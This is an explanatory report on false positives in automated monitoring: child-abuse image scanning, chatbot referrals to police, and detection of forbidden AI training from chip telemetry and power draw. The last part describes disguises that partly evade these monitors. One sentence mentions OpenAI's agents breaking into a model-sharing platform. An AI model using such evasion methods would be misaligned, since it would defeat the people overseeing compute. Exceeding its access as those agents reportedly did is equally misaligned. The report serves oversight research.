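Collisions may also have caused few of the reversals. Meta could have restored a picture because its fingerprint was on the list by mistake, because a classifier had misjudged it, or because a user had explained the context. Meta's ratio therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the collision estimates.

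Google's figures are a better test because they include the matches that reviewers rejected. The portrait tests imply that PhotoDNA, at its stricter threshold and with a list of a million entries, would falsely match one picture in 20,000. If Google's fingerprints had the same false-match rate on ordinary traffic, ten false matches would mean that Google had scanned only 200,000 items from the EU in a year. LinkedIn scanned more than a hundred times as many. Google's list and fingerprints may differ from those in the tests, but its rate of false matches on everyday pictures is almost certainly far below the portrait rate.

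### Half of the tips to the German police

NCMEC sends its reports about users in other countries to the police there. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 such tips in 2024, according to the interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025). Of these, 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law and 99,375 were not. The share was similar in 2023. Germany reported 180,287 tips to the Commission for that year, and a government answer published by the Bundestag (2025) puts the number of relevant tips at 89,336.

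Little has changed since. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day in June 2026, of which only a little over half were relevant. In 2025, Austria's tips rose by 19% to 21,830, according to a reply published by the Austrian parliament (Österreichisches Parlament), but NCMEC cases in the German state of Lower Saxony fell by 6.5%, according to the Niedersächsisches Innenministerium's *Cybercrime und Kinderpornografie in Niedersachsen 2025*. DW's *Germany records rise in sexual violence against children* (2026) reports that the BKA's national overview for 2025 put sexual abuse offences against children under 14 at 17,126, but this figure counts crimes from every source, not tips.

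Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, told Meister that almost half of the tips were *Falschmeldungen*, or false reports. The term is a fair description of tips that are useless to police, but the figure is a misleading measure of how often the software is wrong, because a tip can be useless for reasons unrelated to the match.

A scanner may flag a picture wrongly because the software confused it with another or a classifier misread it. Google's figures suggest that such errors are rare for fingerprint matching. A match can also be correct but the picture lawful where the user lives. US law treats sexually explicit pictures of anyone under 18 as abuse material, while German law exempts some pictures that teenagers of 14 or over make with each other's consent and keep to themselves. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes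 under Swedish law. When a scanner flags a teenager's lawful intimate pictures, it has worked as designed, but strangers have looked at the pictures and sent them to the police.

Other tips describe a real crime but contain too little information to identify a suspect. An internet address, for example, is useless if the provider no longer knows which customer was using it. heise's *Sexual abuse* reports that Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said 75% of leads allowed the police to identify a suspect, and that this would rise to 95% if providers had to keep the addresses for three months. Some of the tips with too little information are probably among the 106,353 relevant ones, since a tip can be relevant without identifying anyone. The ministry's press release doesn't divide the remaining 99,375 by cause, so nobody can use it to calculate how many were wrong matches.

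Münch also said that the BKA passed cases on to state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024. Several tips often concern the same user, and the police may combine them into one case, so the other 190,000 tips were not necessarily false. The same caution applies to Denmark, which opened 2,097 cases from 10,918 tips that year. In September 2026 Rupp, Jünger and colleagues asked the government, in a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD (*Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, 2026), how many of the 106,353 relevant tips had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. The answer would show how useful the tips are, but not how many of the people involved were innocent, because police also drop cases for lack of evidence.

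The BKA has also sent out false reports. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes an urgent BKA notice that told the hosting company Flokinet to remove two videos with allegedly criminal content. One showed the film composer Hans Zimmer at work, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. Both videos were on YouTube, and the Flokinet service that had given access to them had been offline for six months. Flokinet pointed out the mistake within two hours. The BKA withdrew the notice four days after sending it, after Meister had asked about the case.

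The BKA explained that it automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks hosts to delete the linked content, so a harmless link posted on such a platform can end up in a notice. No scanner had mistaken the videos for other material. A list of fingerprints compiled this way would produce false accusations even if the fingerprints never collided.

### A father's photographs

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), by Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times*, describes the best-documented false accusation. In February 2021, a San Francisco father whom Hill called only Mark noticed that his son's penis was swollen and painful, and he photographed it with his phone to track the problem. It was a Friday night during the pandemic, and a nurse asked the parents to send pictures before a video appointment the next day. Mark's wife sent some close-ups. The doctor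 prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

The phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier for new abuse images flagged them. Two days after taking them, Mark lost his Google account, and with it his email, his contacts and the pictures of his son's first years. Google was also his mobile phone company, so he lost his number too, and could no longer receive the security codes he needed to log in to other accounts. He wasn't very worried at first, because he had once worked on software that removed videos after complaints from users, and assumed that a person would look at his case and see the mistake.

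Mark filled in an appeal form and explained the infection. Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason. It had also looked through the rest of his account and found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember the video and no longer had access to it, but he thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

Google reported him to NCMEC, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation. They obtained a warrant for everything in his account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark to tell him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021, about ten months after it began. He sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore the account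 and later said it would delete it permanently. When Hill asked about the case, Google stood by its decision and said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos.

Hill also found a father in Houston with nearly the same story. He had photographed his son for a doctor in February 2021, lost his Google account, and could not get it back after the police cleared him.

Google's human reviewers were supposed to prevent this kind of mistake, but they could see the pictures and not the nurse's request, and they confirmed the flag. The police had the context and cleared him. A reviewer who sees only a picture can recognize that a photo of a hatchet was flagged because of a collision, but will often be no better than the classifier at telling a medical photo from an abusive one.

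The case would also not have appeared as an error in Google's error ratio, which covers fingerprint matches, because a classifier flagged Mark's photos. Even if the ratio had included the classifier's flags, Google would have counted these as correct, because its reviewers had agreed with the software. The two fathers' cases can't show how common such mistakes are, but they do show that a company can report an error ratio close to zero while standing by accusations that the police have found to be false.

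### Whether the flood came

Not every flagged message becomes a report. When critics of scanning infer millions of false reports from the number of messages scanned, they are calculating the number of false flags.

NCMEC counted 950,817 reports concerning the EU in 2024, after removing duplicates, so European police can't have received millions of false ones that year. If the German share of irrelevant tips applied to the whole EU, about 460,000 of those reports would have been useless to police. The total for the three years from 2022 would be about 1.8 million. A critic can reach "millions" only by adding up several years, assuming that the German share holds in every country, and counting each irrelevant tip as a false report. Worldwide, NCMEC received 19.85 million reports in 2024, so millions could have been useless, but that is a guess based on one country's law.

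Child-protection groups, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, respond that the predicted flood of false alarms never came. The evidence mostly supports them on fingerprint collisions. Google's reviewers rejected only ten matches in 2024, and nobody has produced evidence that collisions reach the police in large numbers.

The reply is weaker in other respects. The lack of known victims is weaker evidence when people may not know why they lost an account, or may be too ashamed to complain in public. PhotoDNA's record is also poor evidence about classifiers, which scanning increasingly depends on. NCMEC's reports of grooming in the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, while the number of images, videos and other files in its reports fell by half. Some of the grooming reports may have begun with a user's complaint, but those that began with software came from systems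 that classify language. Yubo's moderators rejected 13% of the flags from such systems, about 24 times Google's rejection rate for fingerprint matches.

Police did receive large numbers of irrelevant or low-priority tips. The BKA had to sort out an average of about 270 irrelevant tips a day in 2024, and heise describes its officers as already overwhelmed. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to deal with low-priority NCMEC reports, some of which had been waiting since 2018. Most of these tips were probably not scanner errors, but they still take up time that officers could spend on children in danger, which was part of what critics had warned about.

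The police don't want the tips to stop, however. The BDK, Germany's detectives' union, said in April 2026 that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse images begin with companies' automated detection. Investigators may find a source well worth having if half its tips are useful, but that rate is much harder to accept for people whose pictures are in the other half.

### The Commission's finding on proportionality

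EU law allows an intrusion on privacy only if it is proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the harm. The European Commission had to assess whether the derogation, the exception that let companies scan, met this test. It concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer, but that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". It declined to set a minimum number of rescued children for scanning to count as proportionate, because abuse severely harms each child.

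As benefits of scanning, the Commission cited thousands of identified children and millions of images and videos that companies had removed. It is unclear how many of the children were identified because of scanning. Member states counted 22,473 identified children in 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose figures include cases unrelated to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and found six in a year with 18,276 tips. Scanning's contribution across the EU is somewhere between these extremes, and the Commission acknowledged that it could not calculate the figure. Identifying six children is still a serious argument for scanning, even if the other tips achieved little.

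The harms are even harder to assess. The companies did not tell the Commission whether they scanned in the least intrusive way available. They also did not give separate error figures for each technology, so the Commission could not tell whether a given mistake came from a reliable fingerprint or an unreliable classifier. Even the number of tips is in doubt. For 2023, Poland counted 117 reports, while NCMEC counted 108,800 concerning Poland.

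The data were so poor that the Commission could hardly have found indications that scanning was disproportionate, even if it was. Its conclusion is defensible as a description of the evidence, but it does little to show that the system is accurate enough. In November 2024 the Commission adopted a standard form for the companies' reports, intended to make their figures comparable. None of the five companies used it for that year's data. They argued that it had come too late.

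## What monitoring of AI services has produced

In 2025 Amazon sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) more than a million false reports of child abuse images, more than all the reports NCMEC received about the EU in 2024. Amazon made the reports while cleaning data to train AI models, not while searching anyone's messages.

### Amazon's million false reports

AI developers train models on huge quantities of text and images copied from the web, and a few of those images show child abuse. Amazon therefore ran fingerprint matching on public web data before training, removed whatever matched, and reported each match to NCMEC. Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 reports. They confirmed 4,376, a precision of 0.4%, and rejected the rest.

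Google's reviewers, by contrast, rejected only 0.54% of fingerprint matches from EU users in 2024. Both companies were looking for known images, so the method alone can't explain the difference. An Amazon spokesperson explained that the company had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, knowing that it would produce many false positives (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star's reprint of a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation).

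A long list may have added to the problem. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million fingerprints with companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Amazon hasn't said which list or fingerprinting method it used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the error came from the threshold.

The false-positive rate is also unknown, because Amazon has disclosed only that it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. If it scanned ten billion, the rate was about one in 9,100. Amazon could have advertised either result as more than 99.9% accurate. The base rate is just as uncertain: confirmed images would make up 2.2 per million items if Amazon scanned two billion, close to the 2.7 per million that Microsoft found in 2024, but only 0.4 per million if it scanned ten billion.

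For 90% of its reports to be right, Amazon could have sent at most 486 false ones alongside the 4,376 real ones. It sent 2,250 times that many, so even without knowing how many items it scanned, we can tell that its false-positive rate was 2,250 times too high for that precision.

The loose threshold made sense for removing pictures, because a developer loses almost nothing by dropping 250 harmless pictures from a collection of billions to get rid of one that shows abuse. But someone at NCMEC has to deal with each report. Amazon used the same threshold for both decisions, when it could have removed every match and reported only those that a person had confirmed.

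Checking first would have been practical. At ten seconds a picture, reviewing 1.1 million matches would take about 3,050 hours, less than two people's work for a year. Reviewers already verified fingerprint matches in Amazon Photos, the company's storage service, which reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Amazon therefore used human review where a report could lead the police to one of its customers.

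Even the count of 4,376 depends on how accurate the reviewers were. If they wrongly confirmed one in every 1,000 harmless pictures, about 1,100 of the 4,376 would be harmless. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the shared list, but Amazon hasn't described how its review worked.

Tips from people were far more precise than the scan. Hotlines sent Amazon 676 notices of possible abuse material in 2025, and Amazon confirmed 595 of them, or 88%. Those notices concerned 208 accounts, and Amazon found abuse material in 133.

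### Reports that nobody could use

The million false reports probably led to no false accusations, because they didn't identify anyone. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from and that NCMEC could do nothing with the reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* says they didn't include the pictures or their fingerprints. NCMEC makes every report available to US federal police, but these would have given an investigator nothing to follow up.

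The few correct reports were also useless. NCMEC can ask a website to take down an abuse image only if it knows where the image is. Amazon said in January that it didn't have the details needed for a usable report because of how it sourced the data. After its review, Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for confirmed images, which suggests that at least some reports could have included an address from the start.

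Journalists and politicians drew the wrong conclusion from the number of reports. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. It ran the story under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image.

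The confusion arose because NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for pictures made by AI, for prompts that ask for such pictures, and for real photographs found in training data. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that a day later the *Times* published a correction that added only that the total included attempts to make such images. NCMEC called the increase alarming in a blog post, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the *Times* article.

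Bloomberg's investigation corrected that mistake but led to another. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, at first concluded that all 380,000 reports concerned known images of real victims. An update the next day noted that many of the reported images might not show abuse, and that NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. In April, nine months after the *Times* article, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had retracted 1,093,671 reports and added filters to its scanner.

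NCMEC still includes the Amazon reports in its total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, but it also gives a more useful figure that excludes them. More than 182,000 reports, about an eighth of the total, involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI send NCMEC far fewer reports than Amazon did, but they publish less about how many are wrong.

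| | Reports to NCMEC | Reports found false | Items scanned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon, training data, 2025 | 1,098,047 | 1,093,671 | "billions" |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 15,079 | not published | not published |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 126,597 | not published | not published |

Anthropic separates its reports by method. It lists 12,614 from fingerprint matches, 2,018 from a classifier, and 193 about grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than its total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives only the number of reports and the number of pieces of content in them, 126,226.

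OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's and 69% higher than its own total for the first half of 2025. OpenAI may have more users uploading pictures, and it reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, so the higher total doesn't show that ChatGPT has more offenders per user or a less accurate scanner. The total counts reports rather than people. OpenAI explains in its notes on the 2025 figures that several reports can concern the same user or picture, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases.

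To calculate the precision of these monitors, an outsider would need to know how many flags each one raised and how many the reviewers rejected. Anthropic's 2,018 classifier reports could have come from 2,100 flags or from 200,000. If all the reports are correct, the classifier's precision would be 96% in the first case and 1% in the second. An outsider would also need to know how many reports NCMEC or the police later found to be wrong, because reviewers sometimes confirm a false flag, as Google's did with the San Francisco father's photographs.

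Amazon's 0.4% is a poor guide to either company, because few developers would choose such a loose threshold for reporting their own customers. If Anthropic uses an ordinary threshold, the precision of its fingerprint matches is probably much closer to Google's 99%.

NCMEC publishes one outside check on the quality of reports. It lists the companies that filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and gave too little information in more than half of them to show where the offence took place. The list includes Amazon's AI division, Elon Musk's xAI, and Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with fictional characters. It also includes Lightspeed Systems, which sells software that schools use to monitor pupils online. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

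But a report can have all the necessary details and still be wrong. When a chatbot company reports an innocent customer, the police may receive a name, a picture and a location, so one such report can do more harm to an innocent person than all of Amazon's million reports.

### Suspensions by mistake

Users are more likely to notice a mistaken suspension than a mistaken report, because a suspension stops them from logging in. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts. It restored them after 2 hours and 42 minutes and emailed the users, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice.

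A company can discover this kind of error quickly because many people complain at once. It is much harder to notice when a classifier misjudges one novelist or security researcher, because that person's complaint looks like those from people who did break the rules. Published totals don't help much either. Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 covers breaches of several policies, so it doesn't show how common bans for suspected hacking are.

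According to Google, the most publicised case of 2026 was not about AI use. On 28 November a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He said that Antigravity, Google's programming agent, had required an identity check before he could use its models, and that he was banned while trying to complete it. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that millions of people saw the post, and that many developers took it as proof that subscribing to Google's AI could lead to them losing their email.

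Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts and said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. Google didn't say what had triggered the system, but repeated attempts to pass an identity check might look like a hijacking, so Noah's story and Google's could both be true.

A second developer, Ed Andersen, claimed that same weekend that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone. According to him, the freeze stopped his advertising income and got his YouTube channel suspended from the programme that pays creators. Elon Musk and others discussed the case as if he had lost his whole Google account, but he hadn't claimed that.

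If Andersen is right, the damage spread because several services depended on one payments account. The San Francisco father similarly lost his phone number and, with it, access to the security codes for accounts at other companies. Sharma notes that developers worry less about a ban from Claude or from OpenAI's programming tool, because they would lose only that tool.

Locking a whole account makes sense when it may have been hijacked, because a thief who controls someone's email can reset their other passwords, but that reason doesn't apply to a customer who has asked a chatbot something forbidden. Google says it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity and then disables only the service they misused. If it keeps to this policy, a false flag on a prompt will do much less damage than the flag on the father's photographs did.

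### From a conversation to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation about violence can reach the police. Software flags the conversation, and trained reviewers read it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small share of cases goes to a more thorough investigation, which rates the risk against a set of criteria. OpenAI informs the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

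These reviewers have an advantage over the ones at Google, who saw the father's photographs but not the nurse's request for them. But they may not have much time. OpenAI's earlier policy, *Helping people when they need it most*, called the reviewers a small team, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with millions of messages.

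*佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news item from IT之家 based on reporting by *USA Today*, describes a referral that proved justified, concerning a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. His messages soon turned to rape and murder, and he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his chats.

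Officers went to check on the woman. She told them the man had been harassing her with calls and messages since she left him, and she had kept screenshots. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Under the plea deal, he received eight years' probation, with no prison sentence and no felony conviction on his record.

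The plea doesn't prove that he would have killed her, but the police had more than the chats to rely on, because the woman's evidence showed that he was already committing a crime. When a referral is about someone who has only typed violent thoughts, officers have much less to check and may have to judge how dangerous the person is from the messages alone.

It is therefore important that the police see the whole conversation. An officer in the Florida case said that the file contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer held for 54 days makes the same complaint about the material in that case. The Florida file makes the lawyer's claim more believable but doesn't confirm it. A violent message can mean something different if the user is answering a question or continuing a story that the chatbot has helped write. OpenAI's reviewers can read both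 sides, so the police may be making a more serious decision with less context than the company had.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, it supports this claim with links to news reports on the case of the Brazilian farmer, who denies his guilt, and a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases can't show how often the other referrals were right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't said which figures the reports will contain.

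Even if every referral were wrong, OpenAI would be reporting only about 800 innocent people a year out of hundreds of millions of users, so the risk to the average user is very small. The risk may be much higher for people who write violent fiction or talk to a chatbot about their anger instead of acting on it, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that would show how much higher.

### After Tumbler Ridge

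OpenAI has faced far more criticism for not making a referral before the attack in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. The attack killed eight people, five of them children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account's activity. Some of them wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI later told a Canadian newspaper that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. False accusations can do real harm of this kind, but few people were willing to consider that after eight deaths.

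British Columbia hired two law firms to explore ways to hold OpenAI accountable. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes used the case to argue that Canada should regulate chatbots immediately. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*).

OpenAI also changed its procedures. In the letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags violent conversations. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if a user kept fixating on hurting someone.

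The attack wasn't the only reason for these changes. O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its referral criteria several months earlier, which was probably before the attack.

Lowering the software's threshold would not have prevented the mistake, because the software had already flagged the account and the people who read the conversations decided not to refer it. A more sensitive monitor would have given them more to read, which could make a small team more likely to overlook the next dangerous user. Looser referral criteria would address the mistake more directly, though nobody knows whether a police visit in June 2025 would have stopped the attack eight months later.

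After a miss is publicised, a company has more to lose from another one. If it considers a false accusation and a miss equally bad, it minimises its expected losses by referring a user to the police once the chance of real danger reaches 50%. If lawsuits and public anger make it treat a miss as 99 times worse, that threshold falls to 1%. A false accusation does the same harm to the person reported in both cases, but the company bears little of that harm, and the person may never learn why the police came.

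Suppose reviewers have 100 cases that each have a 60% chance of real danger and 1,000 that each have a 6% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the company refers only the first group to the police, which contains 60 dangerous people and 40 harmless ones. With a threshold of 1%, it refers both groups, which contain 120 dangerous people, twice as many, and 980 harmless ones, almost 25 times as many. Someone who puts saving lives first may accept this, as long as the police can look into 1,100 cases as carefully as they would 100.

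Amazon chose its loose threshold because it feared a miss that hadn't happened yet. OpenAI was reacting to an actual miss, but outsiders can't tell how many more people it now reports because it gave no referral figure for any quarter before the third quarter of 2026.

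## Detecting forbidden uses of computing power

Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, a cloud company that rents out AI chips usually has no conversations to read. It might have to rely on the customer's identity, the amount of computing and the behaviour of the chips to spot a training run larger than the law allows, a customer barred by sanctions, or a stolen account. Some customers will also disguise what they do, for example by splitting one large run among several providers.

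Much of this monitoring exists only in proposals and laboratories. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training, so inspectors could compare them with the developer's records. In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries that keep records, verify what customers do and sometimes enforce the rules.

### Names, bills and power cables

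The easiest check for a provider is to compare a new customer's name, owners and payment details with a list of barred customers. This can produce collisions, because a harmless firm may share a name with a sanctioned one. It can also miss a barred customer who rents through a shell company. A match is therefore a good reason to ask for documents, but not enough to justify refusing service.

Providers already record chip-hours for billing. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. A run of 10^26 operations, a size that US rules have used as a threshold, then takes 69 million chip-hours, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Very few customers buy that much, so billing records are enough to rule out almost every customer.

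Chip-hours alone can't show whether a customer near the limit exceeded it. A customer that used 70 million chip-hours performed about 7.6 × 10^25 operations if its chips ran at 30% of capacity, and 1.3 × 10^26 if they ran at 50%. The customer may also have spread those operations over hundreds of small experiments, or used them for *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

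A monitor can use the chips' physical behaviour to tell training from inference. In training, a chip passes data forward through the model, works out corrections in a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation, and then updates the model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) look for this pattern in nine readings that the chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamp a probe around a chip's power cables. They found that the update is the clearest sign of training, because the chip briefly becomes less active.

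Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, search for that rhythm with a meter on the building's supply. Inference usually has no steady rhythm, because requests start and finish all the time.

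The signals a monitor can trust depend on who is under suspicion. A cloud company checking a tenant can rely on readings from its own chips, but an inspector checking a government's data centre cannot, because the government controls the software that reports the readings.

### What the tests measured

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests another approach, in which the operator declares what a chip will do and the monitor flags anything else. The four studies report their errors in different units.

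| Study | Test | Result on training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine chip models | 98.9% detected | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip, 930 five-second recordings | 97% of all recordings sorted correctly | No separate rate |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip, compared with declared work | All 188 hidden episodes detected | One in 8.8 hours |
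| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter | At least 96% detected if undisguised | 1% of five-minute windows |

About 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection were training, which helped their classifier reach a precision of 97%, meaning that 97% of the runs it flagged were training. If only one run in 2,000 were training, the same error rates would reduce that figure to 1.6%. The classifier also detects training of any kind, most of which is lawful. If a university fine-tunes a small model on rented chips, the classifier correctly labels the run as training, but the university has broken no rule.

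Disguised training was harder to detect. In the most difficult test, the evaders could study the classifier and hid short bursts of training across the boundary between two of its time windows. After retraining, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of previously unseen disguises of this type. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. This result is more relevant to large runs, but no test used more than eight chips.

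The clearest evidence that classifiers could lead to false accusations comes from testing them in a new setting. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same model of chip. The one hardened against evasion labelled 100% of prompt processing, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text, as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it but completely missed one form of hidden training. The comparison wasn't fair to the classifiers, because the measuring equipment and workloads differed from the original ones. But a regulator who installed a ready-made classifier in someone else's data centre would face similar differences.

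Kimpson's own monitor avoids some of this by learning only the declared work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip served requests for only 28 minutes of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, which by the rule of three is compatible with as many as six an hour. Even at one in 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

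An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm almost all the time. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, where inspectors investigate before they conclude that anyone has broken an agreement.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem for the building meter. At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, an innocent data centre would set it off about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues address this by combining evidence from many windows, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent use. The most effective disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but an operator using it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

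Those figures depend on real data centres behaving like the simulated ones. Some innocent data centres will have their own rhythms, for example if they process prompts in large batches or if the chips' power controllers oscillate, and the meter could flag them day after day. The researchers suggest keeping a catalogue of harmless rhythms for each site, but a cheat who knew the catalogue could train at one of the listed rhythms to avoid detection.

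### 105 suspects and five violators

Suppose a monitor covers 10,000 large customers, five of which are breaking the rules. It catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 105 customers, of which about five are violators, so its precision is 4.7%.

To reach 90% precision, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in 18,000 innocent customers. Confirming that rate would require testing it on about 54,500 innocent customers without a single false flag, but this population has only 9,995. Better detectors would help, but a provider will have to rely on how it handles customers after flagging them.

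105 cases are few enough to investigate properly. If each takes one investigator a week, two people can finish them in about a year. The invented chatbot monitor, by contrast, produced about 10,100 flags from ten million conversations. Investigators also have more evidence to examine, because a company has contracts, invoices and engineers who can explain a workload, while someone who typed a violent sentence may have nothing to show except the rest of the chat. Such records are also a more independent second check than another classifier would be. If investigators wrongly confirm one innocent customer in 100, they will accuse five violators and one innocent firm.

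A false accusation of misusing computing power could do far more damage than a wrongly closed chatbot account. A cloud customer may run software for hospitals or thousands of small businesses, which would stop working if the provider cut the customer off. If the accused is a state, its rivals may retaliate or abandon an agreement, and some may welcome a false alarm as an excuse to do so. If a monitor wrongly flags 100 customers each month and its errors are independent, it will flag about 1,100 innocent customers at least once in a year. If unusual workloads cause the errors, the same 100 customers will face an investigation every month.

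A provider usually has time to ask questions before acting. A 90-day run will be only about 8% further along after a week's investigation, so the provider can normally leave the chips on while it checks. A hijacked account needs a faster response, because the thief is spending the customer's money.

Cloud companies' efforts to detect cryptocurrency mining are the nearest thing to a working precedent for detecting forbidden uses of computing power. Thieves often mine on accounts they have broken into, so a provider that suspends an account for mining may be punishing the victim. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues that used chips' performance counters to find covert mining. The study predicted that miners could hide by slowing down, though they would earn less. Losing profit would deter many miners, but perhaps not a government that badly wants a powerful model.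 Laboratory tests like this also can't measure how many suspended customers are innocent, which is the most important thing to learn from the mining precedent.

### The threshold is a classifier too

A monitor can measure a training run perfectly and still flag the wrong developers if the legal threshold is in the wrong place. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. Governments use the number of operations to guess which models might be dangerous, so the threshold works as a classifier with a single input.

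Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN added that the figure includes the later stages of training, and worried that it undermines agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26 operations.

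A developer can therefore build a very capable model without triggering the rule. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion and said that the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing models, because they relied only on the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

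Outsiders who estimate a model's training compute from its abilities can wrongly suspect its developer of hiding a training run. Suppose they know that a model this good used to take 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and they see that its developer never filed a report. If training methods have become three times as efficient, the developer needed only about 7 × 10^25 operations, too few to require a report. A country could attract the same suspicion by releasing a better model than its known chips seem able to produce.

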